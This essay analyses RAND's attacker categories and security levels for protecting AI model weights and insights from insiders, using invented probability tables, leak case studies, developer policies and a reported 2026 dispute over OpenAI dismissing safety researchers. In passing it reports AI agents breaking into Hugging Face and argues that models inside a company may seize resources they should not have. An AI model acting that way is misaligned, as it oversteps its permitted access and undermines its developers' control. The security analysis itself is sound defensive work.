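Taken as a whole, the OC3 column describes an attacker with both a gang's hacking skills and an employee's access. Some real attackers fit that description, such as a gang that pays an employee, but most in the category have only one or the other. The table has no column showing how likely an insider acting alone is to succeed.

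Planning defenses against this combined attacker is cautious, but the category can mislead companies about who is likely to attack them. A small AI company may reasonably decide that no gang would spend $1 million on attacking it, and conclude that it can ignore OC3, even though any company with employees has potential insiders.

### A ranking that reverses

Insiders are hard to place, as an example shows. Suppose a company keeps its weights on a server, and two people want to steal them. One is a skilled hacker with no access. The other is an employee whose job lets them copy the weights, but who could not break into anything. The company is considering two defences: installing fixes for software flaws as soon as they are available, and requiring more than one person to authorise any copying of the weights.

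All the percentages in this table are invented for illustration:

| Defences in place | Hacker's chance of success | Employee's chance of success | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 60% | Employee |
| Prompt patching only | 10% | 60% | Employee |
| Multi-party authorisation only | 40% | 5% | Hacker |
| Both | 8% | 5% | Hacker |

Patching cuts the hacker's chance of success to a fifth of what it was but does nothing about the employee, who uses permissions rather than software flaws. Multi-party authorisation nearly stops the employee, who has to persuade or deceive a colleague. It does much less against the hacker, who may use an unpatched flaw to take control of the server itself without triggering a request for approval. The hacker's figure in the last row (50% × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8%) is based on the assumption that the two defences act independently.

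If the company ranks the employee and the hacker on a single scale, neither order is a safe guide to both defences. If the employee ranks higher, a defence that stops the employee should also stop the hacker, but the hacker still has a 40% chance of succeeding against multi-party authorisation alone. If the hacker ranks higher, patching should be enough to stop both, but the employee still succeeds 60% of the time.

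A better-designed approval system, such as one that keeps the weights encrypted until two people supply their keys, would hold back the hacker as well. But the exact figures matter little, because the ranking reverses whenever one defence leaves the hacker ahead and another leaves the employee ahead.

The order in which a company adopts the defences also matters. RAND's benchmarks call for moderately frequent software updates at SL1, frequent ones at SL2 and very frequent ones at SL3, where multi-party authorisation first appears. A company that climbed one level at a time would therefore spend a while in the second row of the table, with good patching but no second approver. RAND generally advises organisations to put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next, but says those that need to reach several levels within a few years may have to start on the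 slower measures early.

### What a single ranking requires

To generalise the example, describe each attacker by skill *s*, access *a* and resources *r*. For any defence *d*, let *p_d(s, a, r)* be the attacker's chance of success. Assume only that more skill, access or resources never lowers that chance.

If attacker X has at least as much of all three as attacker Y, then X is at least as likely as Y to succeed against every possible defence. Mathematicians say that X dominates Y. A company can then rank X above Y without knowing which defences anyone will use, and whatever stops X will also stop Y.

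If X has more skill and Y has more access, neither is guaranteed to do better against every defence. X does better where the outcome depends almost entirely on skill, and Y where it depends on access. Dominance therefore ranks only some pairs of attackers, while a single scale has to place every attacker.

A single scale mostly works well for RAND's outside attackers. From OC1 to OC2 to the syndicates in OC3, they gain people, time, money and infrastructure, and none of them starts with access. The scale does not fit insiders, because they have more access than an OC2 professional and usually less of everything else.

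RAND's word "monotonic" applies to OC3 as a category, since the syndicates can do anything a lone professional can, but not to everyone in it. An unskilled researcher belongs to OC3 but could not find an unknown software flaw, which an OC2 attacker has a 20–40% chance of doing.

A company can rank any two attackers if it holds the defences fixed, because each attacker then has one probability of success. RAND does this by scoring attackers against a target with SL1 protection. The old ranking can be wrong once a company changes its defences, which is the purpose of moving up the security levels.

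### RAND's case for the grouping

RAND anticipated much of this criticism. In a note to its definitions, it explains that it grouped the OC3 attackers because defending robustly against either kind takes a comparable level of investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. On this reading, the third level ranks attackers by how expensive they are to stop rather than by their strength, which is a coherent basis for a scale and useful for planning a budget.

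The claim that a robust defence against insiders costs about as much as one against syndicates is hard to check, because RAND gives no separate cost estimates for the two. The first useful steps against insiders can also be much cheaper than a robust defence, as with the limits on removable media that the Pentagon imposed within about a year of Manning's leak, so the cost of a complete defence is no reason to postpone them.

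RAND's other answer is that SL3 includes every measure needed against either kind of attacker. A company that reaches all of SL3 is in the last row of the invented table, where neither the hacker nor the employee has much chance. This is the best reply to the reversal, because a company with every measure does not need to know which attacker ranks higher.

Combining hackers and insiders in one level is less helpful before a company reaches SL3. A company that says it is most of the way there might have finished nearly all the measures aimed at hackers and few of those aimed at staff, or the reverse. The single number does not distinguish these cases, even though very different people could steal the weights in each.

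Defenses that would stop each of two attackers alone may also fail when the two work together. If a gang pays the employee in the example, the employee can supply the first approval, and the gang's hackers can steal the password of a colleague who would give the second. RAND partly addresses this. At SL3 it asks for two independent layers of security and tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, either because they work there or because they know of undiscovered flaws. It also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from outsiders who take over an employee's account. The Aurora attackers entered Google in a similar way, through an employee's computer.

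RAND invites readers to adapt the scheme by finding the category that best fits a particular threat and adjusting their defences where the fit is poor. A security team with the full document could notice, for example, that SL2 omits insiders and adopt some of the SL3 measures early.

People outside the security team are more likely to encounter the levels in abbreviated form. In her talk, Thiergart summed up SL3 as protection against "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", which is accurate but omits the caveats. AI developers' safety policies also tend to define levels by the attackers a model should withstand. RAND wanted a shared vocabulary for such policies because organisations that define their own requirements "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what security takes. Every adaptation of the levels loses some of that comparability, since a regulator who hears that two companies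 are at SL2 can't tell that only one has adjusted the level to cover insiders.

### Can a state simply recruit an insider?

Another defence of the scale is that a government able to mount an OC4 operation can have both skill and access, because it can bribe or threaten an employee or get its own agent hired. If so, strong states dominate insiders in the sense above, and the top of the scale is in the right order.

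RAND's scores give this some support. OC4 attackers score 4 for bribery and extortion and 3 for planting a candidate, and OC5 attackers score 5 for all three. OC3 attackers, which include syndicates, also score 4 for bribery, and that is a fairly good reason to place syndicates beside the insiders they might pay.

A score of 4 means a 60–80% chance that bribery will help an operation against a target with only basic security. An employee who has decided to steal the weights already has access, while a state using bribery has to find a suitable person, approach them, and accept the risk that they will report it.

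The state's chances also depend on how many people it can approach. Suppose each person with access has a 2% chance of agreeing (another invented figure), independently of the others. With 100 such people, there is about an 87% chance that at least one would agree. With ten, it is about 18%. The claim that states can always match an insider's access is therefore most plausible at a company that gives many people access, and becomes less plausible as the company restricts it.

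There is little public evidence on how often states succeed in recruiting employees, because governments try to keep such recruitment secret. RAND's experts also differed widely on methods of this kind. In the insider cases described earlier, no court or inquiry has publicly established that a foreign state recruited the person before the material was taken.

Even if states can always recruit an insider, that justifies the ordering only at the top of RAND's scale. It doesn't settle how an insider compares with an OC2 professional, who has more skill but less access and, by RAND's scores, little chance of bribing anyone.

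In RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build better models, participants rated threats involving human intelligence as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. They gave the same rating to risks from weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures. RAND's 2024 scores for stealing model weights gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion. The difference is probably due largely to the kind of secret, since a careless remark can give away an idea but not a model's weights. The 2026 study also counts former employees as a risk that even the least capable attackers can exploit.

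Yet the 2026 study reprints the same five definitions, with insiders still in OC3, though it spreads the defences against them over several levels. Staff exit procedures and need-to-know sharing appear at the second level, and a formal insider-threat programme at the third. At the fourth, strict divisions between areas of research limit what a state's planted employee could reach, since RAND concedes that such people remain difficult to detect. This is more sensible than the definitions suggest, because it treats a careless leaver, a thief and a spy as different problems.

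### Schemes that keep attributes apart

RAND's note on its single scale refers to STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for sharing information about cyber threats, which describes some of the attributes that the scale merges separately. A STIX record of an attacker has fields for the type of actor, technical sophistication, resources and motives. The types include disgruntled and accidental insiders, and the resources range from those of an individual to those of a government.

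In STIX, an analyst could record Manning as an insider with minimal sophistication and an individual's resources, without deciding whether she outranks a criminal gang. But STIX treats being an insider as a label and has no scale for how much the insider can reach, so a disgruntled receptionist and a disgruntled researcher would look the same. It is also a format for describing attackers, so it does not show a company which defences to buy, which is the question RAND set out to answer.

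ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for the control systems in factories and power plants, does connect attackers to defences. RAND cites it as a framework that gains clarity by covering a narrow kind of system. The standards also use the abbreviation SL, but their four main levels do not correspond to RAND's. The first covers casual or accidental violations. The other three cover deliberate attacks and are defined by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Level 2 assumes simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation, while level 4 assumes sophisticated means, extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation.

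Naming four attributes does not solve the problem, because all four rise together from one level to the next. A plant engineer with a grudge has specialist skills and high motivation but few resources, and so falls between the levels. Access isn't one of the four. The standards are more helpful in letting an operator set a separate level for each of seven groups of requirements, such as identifying users, controlling what those users may do, and restricting the flow of data. A plant worried about its own staff could set a higher level for controlling what users do than for the other groups.

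### Access as its own axis

A grid could keep RAND's idea of increasing capability and record access separately. This sketch combines skill and resources along the top, since those tend to rise together among outsiders:

| Access at the start | Everyday computer skills | Professional hacking skills | Resources of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Amateurs (OC1) | Lone professionals (OC2) and syndicates (OC3) | Intelligence services (OC4 and OC5) |
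| Ordinary staff account | Ding, for documents open to much of Google | An employee who breaks into colleagues' accounts | An agent who gets hired |
| Permission to read the target | Manning; the person who posted LLaMA | A researcher who can also defeat monitoring | A researcher whom a state recruits |
| Control of the systems that store it | A junior administrator | Snowden, roughly | An administrator whom a state recruits |

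The placings are approximate. Snowden's skill, for example, was probably below that of a professional hacker.

A company would mark the attackers it could withstand on a grid, with inside access increasing down the rows and hacking skill increasing to the right. SL2 covers amateurs and lone professionals without inside access, and gives no assurance against insiders. SL3 adds syndicates without inside access and most low-skill insiders. The combined measures give the least assurance in the middle of the grid, against people with both inside access and real hacking skill. Patching mainly protects against attackers with more skill, while least privilege and multi-party authorisation mainly protect against those with more access.

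The middle cells may become more important. Thiergart argued that security at the highest level has to treat AI models as insider threats, because a model running inside a company may try to take control of resources it should not have. Such a model could combine a staff member's access with strong hacking ability. On RAND's scale it would have to count as a syndicate, an insider or a state, and none of the three fits.

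Interest in treating access separately extends beyond theft by employees. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, includes an "Access–Risk Matrix" for developers that let outside parties work with their models.

A twelve-cell grid would be harder to remember and to write into a policy than five levels. It would also need 456 scores, while RAND's table contains 190, one for each of 38 methods at five levels. Since most of RAND's experts commented on only a minority of methods, many of the new scores would be little better than guesses.

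Splitting OC3 into one column for syndicates and another for insiders would be a smaller change that captures much of the benefit. It would add 38 scores, and each security level could then carry a separate rating for insiders. A company that called itself SL2 against outsiders would also have to state its level against its own staff, which it can leave blank under the present scheme. Under RAND's 2026 study, a company can already hold two ratings at once, protecting its weights at the fourth level and its algorithmic insights at the second.

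## Protecting model weights from people with authorised access

A company can guard its model weights against its own staff more tightly than most other secrets. The weights of a leading model are a few very large files, and hardly anyone needs to read them whole. A researcher who studies how the model answers questions has to run it but doesn't need a copy. This is partly why RAND concentrated on weights in its 2024 report. RAND considered a model's architecture much harder to protect, because the design is small enough for an engineer to remember and many people need to know it.

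Several of RAND's measures against insiders rely on the weights being large or on few people needing them, so they protect documents much less well.

### Why Ding's documents were harder to confine

In July 2026 RAND published its companion study on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. RAND consulted 20 specialists in security and AI and identified 44 ways to obtain these insights, 38 from the earlier list and six new. Five of the new ones depend on somebody seeing, hearing or remembering something: watching from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading over a person's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation, and learning from former employees. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later gathers secrets.

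According to RAND, how hard an insight is to protect depends largely on its size, who needs it, where it exists and whether outsiders can infer it. Most of these properties favoured Ding over someone trying to steal weights:

| | Weights of a leading model | Ding's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes | About 14,000 pages |
| Who needs to read it | Few people need the whole file | Engineers across many teams |
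| Where it exists | A few servers, if the company centralises it | Internal pages, notes, laptops and people's memories |
| Value of a small part | Probably little | One page can be useful |

Ding's documents only partly fit RAND's definition. Google's methods for making thousands of chips work together are arguably algorithmic insights, but chip specifications probably aren't. Even so, RAND's example of the risk from former employees is a 2025 indictment that seems to be Ding's, although RAND doesn't name him. The example fits that risk poorly, because Ding copied the documents while he still worked for Google.

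RAND sets out five levels of protection for insights, parallel to its levels for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that each person can reach only some of it. At the second level, teams informally limit sensitive research to people who need it. The third level requires formal lists of who belongs to each compartment, and login systems that enforce them. According to Ding's lawyers, 160,000 people could open many of Google's documents. Even informal compartments would have kept the documents from most of those people, though not from Ding where his own job required them.

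The third level also restricts copying text and capturing screens, which is how Ding got material into his notes. A company could reasonably block copying from a few highly sensitive collections, but blocking it across everything engineers read would be much harder because they copy and paste all day.

RAND's SL2 benchmark already keeps weights off laptops altogether, but RAND acknowledges that isolating insights completely may be infeasible. Insights exist in conversations and documents as well as files, so protecting them restricts more of daily work.

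Insights can also be worth more than the weights of any one model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen model at once, but can apply a stolen training method to several generations of models, given the necessary computers and engineers. A company could therefore lose much of its lead through what its staff know, even if its weights were perfectly secure.

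### Fewer people with access

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people can have each of three kinds of access to model weights. At most 100 people could run their own code on machines that hold the weights, with tight restrictions on what leaves those machines. At most 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Everyone would have to renew their permission periodically, and no outside service would have access. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access.

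Giving fewer people access lowers the chance of a leak. If each of the 4,000 researchers who received LLaMA had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, a leak was almost certain. At the same rate, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 people and 2% with 20. The rate is invented, but when the overall chance of a leak is small, it falls roughly in proportion to the number of people.

A rule against outside access would have prevented the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, but only by stopping Meta and Mistral from sharing the models as they had chosen to. Limiting access to a short list of people would probably have kept Manning away from the diplomatic cables, which few junior analysts in Iraq needed. It would have done less to stop Snowden, who was a systems administrator. Someone has to maintain the machines that hold the weights, so an administrator in a similar post would have good reason to be on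 the list.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut that number aggressively, for example to "the low tens". Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people fall between these positions.

Some of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "access." Hundreds of researchers may need to experiment with a model, but that is a much weaker reason to let them all read the weight files. RAND thinks a company can avoid much of the conflict between security and productivity by giving researchers more restricted ways to work with the weights.

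### Using the weights without copying them

At SL3, even authorised users can't open the weights as an ordinary file. They work through an interface, which is software or a physical arrangement that lets them use the model while making it hard to copy. RAND suggests three:

| Arrangement | What a researcher can do | What protects the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Query the model or train it further | The security team checks that the functions are hard to misuse | Restricts unusual experiments |
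| Limited output | Run any code on a server that holds the weights | Only a little data can leave the server | Researchers may run out of their allowance |
| Isolated room | Work freely with the weights | No network connection, and no storage devices in or out | Expensive and hard to expand |

The reviewed functions need careful checking. RAND warns that even a function with no command for copying the weights can leak them, because many small answers can add up to a copy.

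Manning used Wget to get round the State Department's web portal, which shows why an interface has to be the only way to reach the data. If the server had accepted requests only from the portal, and the portal had limited how many cables each user could open, she could still have leaked cables, but far less than the whole database.

The two senators suggested that researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own computers, which would have given them an interface of this kind. Snowden is a harder case because a system administrator could try to change the interface. RAND therefore counts any edit to the interface's code as a sensitive action and puts it under the same controls as access to the weights.

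An interface can't protect design documents the way it can protect model weights, because an engineer has to read a document to use it. The engineer can then photograph or remember the text.

In 2024 RAND noted that much existing research would not work under any of the three arrangements. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights. A company that adopted SL3 quickly could therefore slow some interpretability research, which matters for safety. It could do this work in the isolated room while it rewrote the tools.

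### Limiting how much can leave

Because weights are so large, a company can make stealing them very slow by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, and Presser's half-hour download of the LLaMA files would have taken more than a century.

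The margin is smaller than it looks because a thief can store the weights less precisely, as in the leaked Miqu files, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size. That would cut 285 years to about 28, still far longer than a model is likely to stay valuable.

RAND's example of a more generous allowance, one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 approved researchers, has a smaller safety margin. On the ten-times assumption, one dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take a useful copy of a one-terabyte model, but all 50 working together would need two months. The 50 allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, although RAND suggests limiting the total to less than 1% a year. RAND offers these figures as illustrations, but a company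 that adopted the allowance without checking the total would break that limit.

At SL4, the limit on outgoing data covers every continuous connection to the outside world. Hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can carry little data, so an administrator like Snowden could not lift it by changing a setting. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the weights' size per year, but says more research is needed to set the figure. The answers a busy commercial model sends to customers count towards that total.

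RAND's experts disagreed about output limits more heatedly than about most other subjects. Some thought the limits an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. RAND accepts that output limits may stop being workable if much smaller models become dangerous. For today's largest models, the arithmetic supports using them, at least against an insider who relies on the network.

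Output limits would not have protected Ding's documents. If a page of plain text takes about three kilobytes, 14,000 pages come to 42 megabytes, which would take less than five days to copy out under RAND's 400-kilobyte limit. Most of the text that Manning, Snowden and Teixeira took is similarly small.

An insider might also carry the weights out on a storage device. At SL3, RAND asks companies to disable USB ports for unapproved devices and to search the premises thoroughly for unauthorised equipment, for example every month. SL4 adds a ban on devices near the machines that hold the weights. These measures address the removable media that Manning used. A monthly search could also find a hidden recorder like the one at OpenAI, but the recorder could have been running for up to a month by then.

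### A second person's approval

A company sometimes has to copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre. At SL3, several people would have to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. At least two people would also have to approve any change to sensitive code. RAND adds that nobody should be able to get round the rule with an emergency override or by opening the files another way.

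A rule like this would have blocked Manning, who copied the incident reports to a disc by herself. It is also a good defence against a repeat of Ding's copying if the target is weights, since an engineer can't pass off a copy of the full model as personal notes.

Two-person approval works less well when the second person approves out of trust. One of Snowden's colleagues typed a password at Snowden's computer, and an intern scanned Ding's badge for him. Neither case involved a formal approval system, but both suggest that colleagues could easily come to approve requests as a favour. Requiring an executive's approval makes this less likely, because the executive has more to lose and is less likely to be a friend. SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before they take effect, so a request that looks routine to a busy colleague gets a second look.

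Companies can require two people to approve any copying of model weights because staff rarely need to copy a whole model, but they can't do the same for every design document an engineer opens. The rule also has to apply to copying itself, wherever the person is, unlike the NSA's two-person rule for server rooms.

### Monitoring that somebody reads

SL2 requires a record of every sensitive interaction with the weights, in a log that users can't edit. SL3 adds software that looks for anomalies, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data, and staff who read samples of the activity. Employees know about the monitoring, which RAND hopes will deter them.

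Logs alone would have added little in the earlier cases, since Manning, Snowden and Ding all left records that investigators used only after the material had been taken. Access to model weights is easier to monitor than an administrator's file transfers or a whole company's network traffic, because few people have a reason to read the whole model and an attempt to do so stands out.

Monitoring also needs time to work, so a company that monitors without limiting output may detect a theft promptly and still lose the model. At the speed Presser reported, a thief would have finished copying LLaMA before most security teams had opened the alert. If output limits make the copying take years, the company has years to notice.

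RAND also lists honeypots, which are decoys that trigger an alert when someone accesses them. A company could leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. RAND reports that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. Decoys seem better suited to catching someone like Snowden, whose tools copied whatever they could reach, than someone like Ding, who chose documents he understood.

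### Insider programmes

The measures so far limit what a dishonest employee can do, while an insider programme tries to identify that employee. At SL3, RAND's version includes background checks on all staff and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems. The AI company also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour and warns them about the consequences of a theft. At SL4, it also occasionally tests employees' integrity.

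RAND cites a US Defense Department report finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues can therefore catch some insiders early, but in most of these cases, presumably, nobody noticed or nobody said so. Teixeira's colleagues did notice, and some kept quiet because they feared an overreaction. Better training might have helped, but only if they had expected a measured response.

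Screening would probably have done little to stop Ding in 2022, when he was a mid-level engineer who had just started talking to a Chinese start-up. Exit procedures offered a better chance. RAND's study includes formal exit procedures in its second security level, which involve recovering devices and confirming that the person has returned or deleted company data. Google had Ding sign a statement that he had deleted everything, but it relied on his word and did not search his history until later.

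RAND's higher levels for insiders intrude much further. At the fourth, employees have to take holidays, so that irregularities can surface while someone else does their work. They also have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and pass through exit checks when they leave secure areas. Those checks might have caught Teixeira's printed pages. The fifth level includes travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Living on site would be an extraordinary condition for a software engineer, and RAND thinks companies would probably need government help to reach that level.

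### Vetting and nationality

Some governments pressure their citizens abroad, sometimes by threatening their relatives. Vetting people by nationality is a poor way to manage this risk.

Limiting access to people who need it can reduce the risk of theft more than excluding people by nationality. Suppose 1,000 people at a company have access to the weights, and 200 of them are citizens of a country whose intelligence service coerces people abroad. If 1% of those 200 would steal the weights, compared with 0.2% of everyone else, the company should expect about two thieves among the 200 and 1.6 among the other 800. Excluding all 200 would shut out about 198 honest people and leave almost half the expected thieves. Cutting the list from 1,000 to 100 by need, without considering nationality, would reduce the expected number of thieves by 90%.

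This example assumes that citizens of the country are five times as likely to steal, which may be far too high. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were Americans who had passed government security checks.

Vetting by nationality can also make coercion harder to detect. An employee whose family is under threat needs to be able to tell the company without losing their job. If the company treats people of the employee's nationality as suspects, the employee has good reason to keep quiet. RAND's advice to teach all staff how to recognise and report an approach avoids this problem, provided the company helps those who come forward.

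US law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, and often because of their citizenship, with exceptions for some government work. The Justice Department's China Initiative showed that suspicion based on origin can lead to weak cases. A fairer policy would apply the same checks to everyone with the same access and look at conduct, such as the undisclosed second job Ding held for nearly a year.

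### Independent layers

Every measure above can fail, so RAND requires independent layers of security. A layer is independent if the company believes it would hold even if all the others failed. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, they count the whole system as failed. At SL3 the testers also receive an employee's login, so they start with an insider's access.

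An employee with permission to use the weights has already passed any security layer meant to keep strangers out. A company with two layers, one of them the login system, may therefore have only one against that employee. It should count its layers separately for each type of attacker. Multi-party authorisation and hardware limits on output still work against someone with a valid login.

Manning seemed to face several layers of protection, including a closed network, a clearance requirement and a guarded room. Her clearance got her through all of them, and a compact disc writer let her copy the files. Disabled ports, as in SL3, would have been a separate obstacle because they would have worked regardless of her clearance.

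### What developers promised in 2025

AI developers have adopted some of these controls, but in 2025 their public policies differed in which insiders they covered. Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights, and that it had begun to limit the rate at which data could leave the systems that held them.

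Shortly before that, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy still covered employees in general, but excluded insiders compromised by a state and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. This is a large exception, since people who already work with the weights are the best placed to steal them with little skill. The announced controls may still have protected against many of these insiders, but the standard did not require Anthropic to show that they did.

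The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND's security level SL2 for models that could significantly help someone build biological or chemical weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so a company could fully follow the SL2 recommendation without planning for a dishonest employee.

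OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more general, listing controls such as least privilege, layered defences and monitoring. These would help against insiders, but they are harder for an outsider to check than a limit on the number of people with access. None of the three policies published such a number. Developers revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not match their current rules.

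### The cost to research and trust

RAND's experts largely agreed on the basic measures at SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and organisational culture. Participants in the later study disagreed about whether strict controls on insights were worth the drawbacks, though neither side denied the drawbacks or the need for protection.

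Restricting access is easier to justify for weights than for knowledge, because limiting who can copy a few files inconveniences a small number of people. Dividing knowledge into compartments makes it harder for researchers to learn from each other, criticise each other's work or notice that another team's model is unsafe. RAND acknowledges that researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which strict compartments would prevent.

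Strict controls can also damage trust. Staff who expect the company to treat mistakes as disloyalty may stop reporting them, including mistakes that would reveal a thief. A rule against sharing sensitive information can apply to a theft, a careless remark or a warning to an outside safety group, so employees need to know how the company distinguishes them.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

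Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of the three dismissed researchers had helped investigate the break-in.

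Korbak said he had been the main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

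Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining staff would conclude they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with such groups.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed in an open letter, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

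The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or who received it, so outsiders can't test the claim, though the company may have good reasons for keeping the details private. Korbak's explanation of the motive is his own inference, and according to KJZZ, none of the three responded to interview requests from NPR, the US public radio network. Both accounts could also be partly true. OpenAI may sincerely have believed that the researchers told METR too much, while the researchers may have believed that the conversations were part of their work.

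If OpenAI is right, the three were insiders like Manning and Ding, because they misused authorised access, although OpenAI has not publicly accused them of taking weights. If the three are right, OpenAI used its rules on sensitive information to remove critics. Which account is right depends heavily on what OpenAI had authorised them to tell METR. A written agreement on which records METR could see, and who could discuss them, would have protected both sides, because Korbak could have pointed to it and OpenAI could have cited a specific rule.

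### Protected ways to raise concerns

The researchers wrote in their letter that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working openly with outside researchers. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reported that they also asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said it agreed about monitoring and would continue to work with independent groups.

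RAND includes whistleblower protection in the second of its five levels for insights, alongside staff training and exit procedures. It asks for a way to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. The recommendation does not mention concerns about whether a model is safe, but staff could use the same channel to report those too.

Such a channel directly improves security by giving an employee who believes the company is doing something dangerous an alternative to contacting a journalist or posting files. It is hard to know how many leaks this would prevent. Ding wanted to build a business, so the channel would not have affected him. Snowden said he had raised his concerns, and the NSA disputed this, partly because there was no clear record. A system that logged each complaint and the reply would at least have shown whether he had.

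The channel for raising concerns has to lead to someone outside the employee's management chain who is allowed to see the secret material. Otherwise a researcher might have to break confidentiality rules to explain why a model is dangerous. An independent reviewer could also check the evidence before the company dismisses someone who has recently raised a concern. In a genuine theft, suspending the person's access at once would protect the weights as quickly as dismissal, and the company could decide about their job after the review.
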